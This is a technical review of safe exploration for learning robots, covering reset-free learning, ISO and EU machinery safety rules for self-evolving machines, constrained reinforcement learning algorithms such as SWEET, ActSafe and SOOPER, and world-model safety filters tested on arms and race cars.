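A reset puts the robot and the objects back in their starting positions between attempts. In MoReFree, Yang and colleagues try to make the robot do this itself. Without task rewards or demonstrations, the agent trains a policy inside a Dreamer-style world model to reach any goal state it receives. A second network scores the policy by estimating how many actions the agent is from the goal.

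The robot spends half of each outing travelling to a goal and the other half exploring. Most goals are unfamiliar states from which the model is likely to learn something. With probability 0.2, MoReFree instead picks two goals in sequence, a state in which the task is complete and then a starting state. On average, one outing in six therefore begins with an attempt to return to the start.

Yang and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks. In seven of them, MoReFree and a simpler version without the returns beat earlier methods for learning without resets, including some that had a task reward or demonstrations. The returns helped most in the three hardest tasks, improving performance by 45%, 13% and 36%. In these tasks, MoReFree collected 1.3 to 5 times as much data from places relevant to the task. Making every goal a task goal gave worse results, so the robot still needed to explore.

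Objects tended to get stuck in corners and against walls, and MoReFree learned to pick blocks up there and bring them back. This helps with safety because the robot recovers without human help, and because regular returns limit how far it drifts into places it doesn't need to visit.

But in these tasks a block couldn't fall off the table. The original version of the pushing tasks confined the block artificially, which made it jitter near the limits, so Yang and colleagues built walls around the table for the harder version. The robot learned to undo its mistakes, but hardly any of the mistakes it could make were permanent. Although MoReFree is reward-free, the robot still had a task and knew its start and goal. A robot with no task could still practise returning to the start, but this wouldn't repair a cup that had broken on the way. The experiments were all in simulation, and Yang and colleagues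 leave real robots to future work.

### Limits on speed, distance and force

Industrial robots have long worked with limits that don't depend on predicting what the robot will do next. The main international safety standard for these robots, ISO 10218-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*), covers mechanical stops, software limits on movement, and two protections for people who work near a robot.

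One is speed and separation monitoring, in which a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows down or stops if they get too close. In simplified form, the robot must begin to stop at a distance of

$$D = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + x_s + m$$

Here $v_p$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $t_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $t_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop, $x_s$ is how far it moves while stopping, and $m$ allows for measurement errors.

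Suppose a hand moves at 1 metre per second and the arm at half that speed. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.2 seconds and 5 cm to stop. The required distance is 45 cm, made up of 30 cm for the hand's movement, 5 cm for the arm's movement before braking, 5 cm for braking and a 5 cm margin. If the arm moves at half the speed and so stops in half the time, the distance falls to about 29 cm. Even a slow arm has to keep well away, because most of the distance comes from the hand's movement. At a small kitchen table, an arm following this rule would be stopped for much of the time that somebody sat there.

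The other protection, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits its force. A limit chosen for an empty gripper may be far too high once the robot is holding something. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres of padding, but 2,000 newtons per square centimetre through a knife edge with a contact area of 0.05 square centimetres. An exploring robot may pick up whatever it finds, including knives that it would never need for a task such as fetching cups, so people have to remove the knives as well as limit the force.

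The standard deals with this problem by treating the robot as an incomplete machine. A second part, ISO 10218-2, covers the hazards of the finished installation, which depend on the job and the tools. This division suits a robot with a known job better than one exploring to prepare for any job, because the installers of an exploring robot have to consider everything within its reach.

An emergency stop adds another layer of protection, but stopping is not always safe. If the stop cuts power to a gripper that needs it to stay closed, the gripper will drop a cup of tea it is holding. A humanoid robot that loses power may fall on somebody, because it stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance.

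### Which robots the standards cover

ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218-1 in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, it puts very weak industrial robots that pose no significant hazard in Class I, where control systems face lower requirements, and all others in Class II. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the edition also specifies how to measure a Class I robot's maximum force and adds cybersecurity requirements. Part 2 of the standard now includes the detailed rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document.

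None of this applies directly to home robots, because the standard excludes consumer products and service robots (ISO, 2025). The nearest equivalent is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots such as mobile servants (ISO, 2014). The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026, but a replacement covering service robots more generally was in final draft, awaiting approval.

These standards fit legged robots poorly because most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, as the engineering association IEEE (2025) found. ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance themselves, and it was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives a three-year schedule starting in July 2025, so the standard is due around the middle of 2028. A humanoid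 exploring a warehouse falls over if it is switched off, which makes shutdown less safe than it looks. Until the new standard is finished, the manufacturer has no ISO standard written for that case.

### European law on machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 governs the safety of new machines until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces it. The regulation contains rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour".

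The regulation exempts machines built specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories. That may cover a custom-made test rig, but probably not an ordinary commercial arm used in a laboratory. The regulation also exempts household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, so the law that applies to a kitchen robot could depend on whether it counts as a household appliance.

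The regulation requires manufacturers to assess the hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way they intend, and to fix the limits of its safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. A robot may learn new ways to push a cup, for example, as long as it does not relax its own speed limit near a hand in a way that could be dangerous.

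The control system of a self-evolving machine designed to work with some autonomy must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". The movement space is easy to define for an arm at a table, but the task is harder because a reward-free robot explores before it has one. A manufacturer could perhaps define exploration itself as the task, but a task that lets the robot move anything within reach to see what happens would be difficult to defend in a risk assessment. The regulation also requires that people can correct the machine at all times and that, where relevant, the machine communicates to operators what it is going to do and why. If ensemble disagreement drives the robot, the reason for an action would be that its models predict different results, which would not help an operator much.

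Emergency stops must work in every operating mode, halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible and create no additional risks. They are a backup and can't replace other protection. Separately, nothing the machine holds may fall or fly off, so a robot holding hot tea can't free a person's trapped finger by dropping the tea. Designers should also avoid monitoring that demands long periods of concentration, which is a reason not to rely on a person to watch a robot explore all day.

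The strictest procedure, assessment by an independent body, applies to any safety component that uses machine learning and has fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. It also applies to any such system built into a machine to perform a safety function. A learned safety filter that kept adapting on the robot would presumably need this assessment. It is less clear whether a network trained once and then frozen would, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour".

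The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moves the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems in machines into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write the new requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes.

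These additional requirements may affect few robots for now. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation also applies, includes the UK government's view that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold. A machine is high-risk only if it belongs to one of the regulation's listed categories, and using a learned policy only to choose movements doesn't place it in one. A robot could therefore explore with a curious policy and rely on conventional speed limits and stops, and its learning would not make it high-risk. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions outside the learned model, but the policy that chooses the risky movements may then receive less outside scrutiny than the component that stops them.

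## Exploring under a safety budget

Without prior knowledge, a robot can't rule out violations while it explores, so Huang and colleagues assume a safe baseline policy. Other algorithms with safety guarantees also start from such a policy and explore beyond it. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that the learner also knows the baseline's expected cost. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends such guarantees to environments that linear functions can describe, but still assumes a strictly safe policy.

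"Strictly" means that the baseline uses less than the full budget. With the earlier budget of $d = 0.01$, or one dropped cup per hundred episodes, a baseline that drops a cup once in 500 episodes has an expected cost of 0.002, which leaves 0.008 for exploration.

### Exploring with a known cost and no reward

SWEET, the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, receives a cost function and a safe baseline policy but no reward. For every policy $\pi$ it calculates a predicted total cost $\hat{J}_c(\pi)$ and an uncertainty $U(\pi)$, which is an upper limit on how wrong the model's predicted total could be. A policy is eligible if its pessimistic cost fits the budget:

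$$\hat{J}_c(\pi) + U(\pi) \le d$$

SWEET then repeats a cycle:

1. Run the current exploration policy, which at first is the baseline, and add the results to the data.
2. Update the model, the predicted costs and the uncertainties.
3. Choose the eligible policy with the largest uncertainty as the next exploration policy.
4. Stop when even that policy's uncertainty is below a threshold.

At first the model is so uncertain that SWEET allows only the baseline. In the version for small environments, other policies become eligible once the baseline's own pessimistic cost is below the budget by at least half of the unspent part. In the example, this cost must be at most 0.006. A policy with a predicted cost of 0.003 is then eligible if its uncertainty is 0.005, but not if it is 0.02.

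After exploration, the robot receives a reward function and possibly a new cost function and budget. The new budget may allow behaviour that the old one ruled out, so the robot needs to know something about policies it was not allowed to follow. SWEET gets this knowledge by mixing policies. A robot that knocks the cup off the table in 0.8% of episodes and follows the baseline in the rest has an expected cost of just under 0.01, which is within budget. Huang and colleagues prove that once the model is accurate enough for all eligible policies, including such mixtures, its error is also limited for ineligible policies.

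The guarantee of "zero constraint violation" therefore limits how often the robot breaks cups on purpose, but doesn't prevent it. Learning this way is also slow. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), which also mixes exploration with a baseline, shows that a robot following the baseline with probability $\lambda$ runs an average of $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ baseline episodes before each exploratory one. With $\lambda = 0.992$, that average is 124.

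### What safety adds to the number of episodes

Huang and colleagues conclude that safety adds "nearly no" episodes to reward-free exploration. With rewards and costs scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1, and ignoring logarithms, their algorithm needs about

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{episodes without a constraint, and} \quad \frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right) \quad \text{with one.}$$

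As before, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $\varepsilon$ the permitted shortfall. $\kappa$ is the part of the budget the baseline leaves unused, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the budget and the lowest cost any policy can achieve.

Both expressions grow in the same way with the number of states, so the safety constraint doesn't make large environments disproportionately harder. The unconstrained figure also matches the best earlier result. However, the constant factor can be large. With a budget of 0.5 and a policy that never causes harm, $1/\Delta^2$ is only 4, but with the cup budget of 0.01 it is at least 10,000. Both expressions are upper limits on what the algorithm needs, so the real increase may be smaller, but "nearly no" is a fair description only when the budget is loose.

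Huang and colleagues prove this result for tabular problems, in which the robot can list every state and count its visits to each one. They also give a version for low-rank problems, in which the probability of each transition depends on two short lists of numbers, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. The algorithm learns these lists, and the number of episodes it needs depends on their length instead of on $S$.

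The low-rank version sometimes takes random actions, so it reserves a third of $\kappa$ to cover the harm they might do. It also still needs a finite list of actions, and the number of episodes grows with the square of the list's length. If each of the seven numbers that control an arm had only ten settings, there would be ten million actions, and the square of that is $10^{14}$, so a real arm needs a method that can generalise from one movement to similar ones.

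### Optimism about information and pessimism about cost

Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, introduced OPAX, a reward-free explorer for continuous movements. It has no safety limit. Its intrinsic reward compares the model's epistemic uncertainty $u_j$ about each part $j$ of the next state with the variance $\sigma^2$ that is due to chance:

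$$r = \sum_j \ln\left(1 + \frac{u_j^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

When $u_j^2 = 4$, the reward is 1.61 if $\sigma^2 = 1$ but 0.04 if $\sigma^2 = 100$, so the robot gets little reward for studying outcomes that are mostly random.

OPAX also plans optimistically. Because its model is uncertain, each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the planner assumes the one that leads to the most informative experience. Sukhija and colleagues prove that this eventually removes the uncertainty everywhere the robot can reach if the dynamics are smooth enough to model with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction with an error bar for every input, with wider error bars where there is less data.

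At a kitchen table, everywhere the robot can reach includes the floor under the table's edge. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, keep OPAX's optimism about information but add pessimism about cost. If $\mathcal{F}_n$ is the set of all dynamics consistent with the data so far, ActSafe chooses

$$\max_{\pi} \; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, f}\Big[\sum_t u(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

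The exploration objective uses the dynamics under which the policy would gather the most information, and the constraint uses the dynamics under which it would do the most harm. If the model's predictions are uncertain about whether a push will send a cup over the edge, the objective favors trying the push, but the constraint is calculated as if the cup will fall.

ActSafe follows this rule for a fixed number of episodes. It then switches to maximising the task reward under the same constraint.

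### How the safe set grows

The best policy for a task may be outside the set of policies that the robot initially knows to be safe. ActSafe needs to enlarge this set without trying unsafe policies, so it compares new policies with ones that it already trusts. A new policy $\pi$ joins the set if, for some safe policy $\pi'$,

$$\text{worst-case cost of } \pi' + D(\pi, \pi') \le d$$

where $D$ limits how much the cost can change between two policies that differ by a given amount.

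Suppose the budget is 1 and a slow push across the table has a worst-case cost of 0.7. A slightly faster push can add at most 0.2, for a total of 0.9, so it joins the set of allowed pushes. A much faster push can add 0.5, for a total of 1.2, so it stays out. More practice with the slow push makes the model more certain and lowers that push's worst-case cost to 0.45. The much faster push now has a worst-case cost of 0.95, so it joins the set even though the robot has never tried it.

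This is a good reason to explore uncertain behaviour even when it earns no reward. A robot that practises only the behaviour that currently scores best may never reduce the uncertainty that keeps a better policy out of the set.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safe policies can form separate regions with no safe path between them, so a robot may be unable to reach some of them. For example, an arm might be able to carry a cup safely past a vase on either side, but gradually changing the left-hand route into the right-hand one would take it through routes that hit the vase. The guarantee of a nearly optimal policy therefore covers only the region that the robot can reach from its starting policies.

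### What ActSafe achieved in simulation

In their first tests of ActSafe, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes on two classic control problems. One was a pendulum that incurred a cost when it swung faster than 6 radians per second. The other was a pole on a cart that incurred a cost when the cart moved more than 0.5 from the centre of its track. Each algorithm explored for ten episodes, then used its model to swing the pendulum or pole upright.

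ActSafe incurred no safety cost during exploration. OPAX violated the limits, and so did a version of ActSafe that used only the model's average prediction. In the pendulum test, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the space of positions and speeds well, but only ActSafe stayed inside the boundary. It did somewhat worse at the final task.

For camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of Dreamer-style world models. Finding the worst case among all plausible dynamics is too hard here, so they add the ensemble's disagreement to the cost as a penalty. They also use a log barrier, a term that becomes very large as the predicted cost approaches the budget, to keep the policy within the budget during training.

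The main tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. The budget was a total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe violated the budget much less than three other algorithms did. It scored slightly lower than LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm that also uses world models.

For the first 200,000 of 5 million steps, these agents collected data without having to respect the safety budget, because a network with random weights can't predict which actions are dangerous. This warm-up, which As and colleagues compare to supervised practice in a controlled setting, is only 4% of the training, but it comes when the agents have learned the least. A real arm that receives 20 commands a second would take almost three hours to complete it.

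A simulator could replace the warm-up. In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulation and then continued in a second with different motors and floor friction. ActSafe stayed within its budget after the change, but versions without the log barrier or the pessimism sometimes exceeded it.

Safety constraints sometimes made exploration faster. On a harder version of the cart task, ActSafe learned enough in a million steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe found the useful states sooner because it had a smaller area to explore. This probably depends on the useful states being inside the safe area. The same restriction might hinder a robot that has to work near the edge of the table.

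### Switching to a cautious policy in time

In SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues let a robot follow its learned policy for as long as it could still switch to a cautious one and finish the episode within budget. The cautious policy, which they call a prior policy, can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the robot checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

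Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far in the episode, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and then follows the cautious policy. The estimate adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty at every predicted step. If the sum of $c_{<t}$ and $Q_c$ reaches the budget, the robot takes the cautious policy's action instead.

Suppose the budget is 1 and the robot has already spent 0.3, perhaps by bumping a plate. It now considers sliding a cup past the plate. The model predicts a further cost of 0.4, and the uncertainty penalty is 0.35, with both numbers already discounted. The total is

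$$0.3 + 0.4 + 0.35 = 1.05$$

so the robot switches to the cautious policy. Without the penalty the total would be 0.7, and the robot would go ahead. If more experience later reduces the penalty to 0.2, the total becomes 0.9 and the robot can slide the cup.

The estimate assumes that the robot will follow the cautious policy after this one action, so a single risky action often fits the safety budget when a whole episode of them would not. The robot can therefore visit and learn from places that the cautious policy would avoid.

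SOOPER trains its policy inside the world model. An imagined rollout ends where the real robot would have to switch to the cautious policy, and the learned policy receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there. Training therefore favours avoiding the switch when the learned policy can safely earn more that way. In two simulated tasks, the agent relied on the cautious policy less and less as training went on.

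The cautious policy also gives the robot a head start on learning. In a navigation task, a rival method that braked whenever it detected danger stayed safe too but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

### A race car among tyres

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a physical robot, a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Delays in the motors and in the cameras that tracked the car made this difficult. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics.

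In five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its safety budget throughout. In a second experiment, the cautious policy learned without a simulator, from 25,000 recorded steps, or roughly ten minutes of driving. The results were similar.

Vignola and colleagues trained a similar car with a different form of pessimism. They require the policy to meet the budget in every sampled model, instead of adding a penalty for disagreement. If five models predict costs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.3, the average of 0.74 is within a budget of 1, but their method rejects the policy because the fifth prediction exceeds the budget. The car stayed within budget in three runs, while a version that checked only the average had higher costs.

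This is encouraging evidence from real machines, which is rare in this field. But the obstacles didn't move, and a motion-capture system measured the car's position, so the model didn't have to find the hazards in a camera image. A kitchen robot would have to avoid moving hazards, such as a person reaching for a cup, without a motion-capture system.

The definition of cost was also fairly lenient. In the experiments by Wendl and colleagues, the cost of hitting a tyre equalled the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a gentle touch incurred little cost. This is sensible for tyres, but by the same measure a robot arm that slowly pressed somebody's hand against a table would incur almost none.

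### Whether to explore before the task

SOOPER receives the task reward from the beginning and adds an intrinsic reward for uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues argue that a separate reward-free phase, such as ActSafe's, wastes computation and experience on learning an exploration policy unrelated to the robot's task. They add that the theory guarantees good performance only at the end, so the robot may perform arbitrarily badly while it explores.

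Vignola and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. Their method pursues the task reward but requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, so the robot does no extra exploration if the best policy for the task is already informative enough. On the pendulum, the method found a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first.

These arguments are convincing when the robot knows its task, but when no task has been chosen, exploration can't hurt performance on it. Sukhija and colleagues compared OPAX with H-UCRL, an algorithm that explores to improve at one task. OPAX did as well as H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for and much better on new ones, such as making a simulated swimmer move away from a target instead of towards it.

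A reward-free phase can also prepare the robot for a different safety requirement, as SWEET does. For example, if a household later decides that the arm must keep away from a new vase, the robot could use a model that covers the whole table to plan around it without more exploration.

SOOPER's safety rule could probably protect a reward-free explorer too, because the proof of its safety doesn't depend on the learned policy's objective. But a curiosity-driven policy favors actions with uncertain outcomes, and the rule penalizes those actions most. The robot would therefore switch to its cautious policy often and might learn slowly.

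### What the guarantees assume

The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER assume smooth dynamics, meaning that a small change in an action causes a limited change in the outcome. Many contacts between objects don't behave this way. If pushing a cup one millimetre further makes it fall 75 cm to the floor, the outcome can change by 750 times as much as the action. With a limit that loose, ActSafe's theoretical rule would have to allow for a 7.5 cm difference in outcome between two pushes that differ by a tenth of a millimetre, so the safe set would hardly grow. The practical version of ActSafe avoids this by checking each policy with its ensemble, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

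**Calibrated uncertainty.** The true dynamics must lie within the model's error bars, with high probability, for every state and action at once. A Gaussian process can guarantee this if someone supplies a correct limit on how complicated the dynamics are. A neural ensemble can't guarantee it, and the weight of the ensemble's uncertainty penalty is chosen by hand in the work by As and colleagues. The proof by Vignola and colleagues requires only one of the sampled models to be close to the truth, but this can take a very large number of samples. With five networks trained on the same careful recordings, none may be close.

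SWEET and SOOPER both need a cost function that is known or can be learned. SWEET receives it in advance. Wendl and colleagues extend their proof to costs the robot must learn, by adding the model's uncertainty about the cost to the predicted cost. The robot must still find out how much each step actually cost, because SOOPER keeps a running total. A motion-capture system can detect when a car hits a tyre, but an arm may have no sensor that detects a scald from spilled tea.

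SOOPER's cautious policy must be safe from every state in which the robot might need it. Standing still, for example, won't help once a cup has begun to tip. The proof assumes that the cautious policy's future cost is never higher than that of the best policy that respects the budget.

The guarantees assume a reset before every episode. The 5 million training steps in Safety Gym amount to 5,000 episodes. If a person needed 30 seconds to tidy a real table after each one, the resets alone would take about 42 hours. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both name learning without resets as an open problem.

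Each reset also renews the budget. If an arm has a budget of 0.01 dropped cups per episode, halving the length of the episodes doubles the number of cups it may drop in an hour. An episode could also end while a cup is sliding towards the edge, before the fall counts against the budget. Yang and colleagues require the policy to remain safe in every state, indefinitely, so the robot can't satisfy the constraint by stopping just before an accident.

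### Why a budget is not a ban on accidents

Because the budget limits only the expected cost, a single episode can far exceed it. Suppose the predicted cost of 0.4 in the SOOPER example comes from a 4% chance of an accident that costs 10. With an uncertainty penalty of 0.2, the total is 0.9, so the robot goes ahead. In 4% of such cases, the episode ends with a cost of 10.3, more than ten times the budget, even though the robot followed the rule.

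The experiments also measure safety by average cost. In Safety Gym, As and colleagues estimated each policy's cost by averaging over 50 episodes, and Wendl and colleagues generally used 128 in their simulated tests. A policy could therefore exceed the budget badly in a few episodes and still pass.

A budget of zero would ban accidents, since costs can't be negative and any accident would raise the average above zero. As and colleagues set the budget to zero for the pendulum. SWEET can't do this, because its baseline must leave some of the budget unused. The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER also model chance as Gaussian noise, which makes very large disturbances unlikely but still possible. In a kitchen with such noise, even the most careful policy would have some chance of knocking over a cup.

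A designer can make serious accidents rarer by giving them a much higher cost. If the budget is 1 and an injury costs 100,000, the expected number of injuries can't exceed one per 100,000 episodes. Checking such a low rate by experiment would take several hundred thousand episodes, however, and the method would still treat an injury as something that enough caution elsewhere can offset. Constraints on individual states would forbid particular situations outright, but Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both leave them to future work.

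## Filters that use the model's predictions to block dangerous actions

A safety filter works on individual states, unlike a safety budget. It checks each action just before the robot takes it, and replaces the action if the model predicts that it would lead to a state from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. The filter doesn't depend on the task, so the same one can check actions from a policy learned from demonstrations, a person steering the arm, or curiosity-driven exploration.

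Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such a filter on a world model in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their method comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that identifies the states that lead to failure whatever the controller does. Classical versions need equations of motion and a written definition of failure, usually a collision. Such equations are very hard to write for sweets falling out of a soft bag, so the world model predicts the motion and labelled images define the failure.

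### From labelled images to a value

First, people mark the recorded images in which something has gone wrong. A small network then learns a margin function $l(z)$, which should be positive for safe latent states and negative for failed ones. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\big(0,\ \delta - l(z)\big) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}} \max\big(0,\ \delta + l(z)\big)$$

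With $\delta = 1$, a safe state adds nothing to the loss when its margin is 1 or higher, and a failed state adds nothing when its margin is −1 or lower.

The margin only identifies failures that have already happened. A cup sliding quickly towards the edge of a table is still on the table, so its margin is positive, even if the arm can no longer stop it. A second function, the value, takes the future into account:

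$$V(z) = \min\Big( l(z),\ \max_a V(z') \Big)$$

Here $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. The value is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it takes the best action at every step from now on. If the value is negative, according to the model the robot has already failed or can't avoid failing.

Nobody can check every sequence of actions, so Nakamura and colleagues train an actor and a critic on imagined rollouts. The method resembles Dreamer's, except that the critic learns to predict the lowest margin along a rollout instead of the sum of the rewards. The actor becomes the fallback policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. This training uses no task reward and doesn't require the real robot to move again.

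At run time, the filter predicts the result of the action that the task policy proposes and applies a simple rule:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(z') > \epsilon \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is a little above zero to allow for errors and delays.

Suppose an arm is pushing a cup towards the edge of a table, and the margin is the cup's distance from the edge in centimetres. At each step the arm can raise or lower the cup's speed by 2 cm per step, or leave it unchanged. The cup starts 20 cm from the edge, moving at 2 cm per step. The policy's output is always to speed up, and the threshold is 1 cm.

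| Step | Predicted result of speeding up | Margin | Value | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 cm from the edge, moving 4 cm per step | 16 | 14 | Allows it |
| 2 | 10 cm from the edge, moving 6 cm per step | 10 | 4 | Allows it |
| 3 | 2 cm from the edge, moving 8 cm per step | 2 | −10 | Brakes instead |

After the second push, the hardest possible braking would bring the cup to 6 cm from the edge and then stop it at 4 cm, so the value is 4. The third push would leave the cup on the table, with a positive margin, but even with the hardest possible braking, it would go 4 cm past the edge at the next step. The filter therefore brakes at step 3, and the cup stops 4 cm from the edge.

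### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In simulation, Nakamura and colleagues had an arm lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the margin function detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

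The task policy had been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still knocked one over in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised the rate of safe success from 64% to 80%. Another filter, which estimated the risk of a violation, reduced failures to 22% only with a setting so strict that 70% of runs never finished.

They then tested the method on a real Franka arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were lifts without spills and 150 were lifts that spilled sweets. To get a policy that would fail, they trained one on 100 demonstrations of people lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so nothing spilled.

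With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder a better policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. When a person steered the arm, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end but only slowed a side-to-side swing.

The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the predictor had never learned how a stiffer bag moves. A filter trained on one household's cups could fail in the same way on a neighbour's cups.

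### Treating uncertainty as a failure

If the model predicts a safe outcome for a movement that its training data didn't cover, the filter will allow the movement. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car. When the car drove into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place.

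Their filter, UNISafe, treats high epistemic uncertainty as another kind of failure. It estimates this uncertainty, $u$, from an ensemble and leaves out the part due to chance. The new margin is

$$\tilde{l}(z, u) = \min\big( l(z),\ \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u) \big)$$

where $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. Suppose a cup is 10 cm from the edge, so $l = 10$, but the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.8 when the limit is 0.5. With $\kappa = 10$, the new margin is −3, and the filter treats the state as a failure although the model predicts that the cup is safely on the table.

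Seo and colleagues set $u_{\max}$ by conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a threshold from held-out examples. They measured the uncertainty in recordings that the model hadn't trained on and set the limit above nearly all of the measured values. This guarantees that the filter will rarely flag familiar movements, but not that it will flag unfamiliar ones.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. The unfiltered policy failed in 41% of 1,000 runs. The original filter, which later papers call LatentSafe, reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. But UNISafe overrode the policy about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for LatentSafe. In addition, 8% of UNISafe's runs neither succeeded nor failed.

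Using the model's uncertainty only partly removes the need for examples of failure. In the simplest car test, 1,000 safe recordings were enough for UNISafe to identify a forbidden area that the car had never entered. With the blocks, a version trained only on successful demonstrations still failed in 28% of runs. For a real game of Jenga, Seo and colleagues used 720 recordings, including 90 failures. When they replayed 50 movements that had made the tower collapse, UNISafe prevented more collapses than LatentSafe.

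### Learning from prediction errors as they happen

An ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction, as Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie*. In their simulation, a slippery patch made a car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty barely changed and stayed below the limit, and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal use a more direct signal. At each step the model predicts the next latent state $\hat{z}_t$, and a moment later the encoder computes the actual one, $z_t$, from a new image. The distance between them is the prediction error, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert$. The filter collects recent errors, derives a radius $q$ from them, and uses the lowest value within that radius of the next prediction:

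$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

In the cup example, the second push had a value of 4 and the threshold was 1. If recent errors in the cup's position give a radius of 2 cm, the pessimistic value is 2 and the push goes ahead. If the radius is 3.5 cm, the pessimistic value is 0.5 and the arm brakes.

The radius adapts so that about one error in five exceeds it. It starts at a fixed maximum, set from calibration recordings, so the filter is most cautious before it has measured any errors. The maximum also keeps the filter from considering latent states that make no physical sense.

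In a simulated test, a Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model and margin function learned from 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which were failures. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi, a method that adjusts the safety threshold when the value network's estimates are inconsistent with one another. One weakness of ACoFi here is that a value network trained on an inaccurate model can produce estimates that are consistent but wrong.

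Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to those of the other filters. The researchers then made the model less reliable by delaying its camera images by two or four steps, or by doubling or halving the time between steps. With these changes, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. UNISafe failed less often, but mainly because it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm kept stalling. The new filter also left more runs unfinished than it had under normal conditions, partly because the task policy had never learned how to resume after an interruption.

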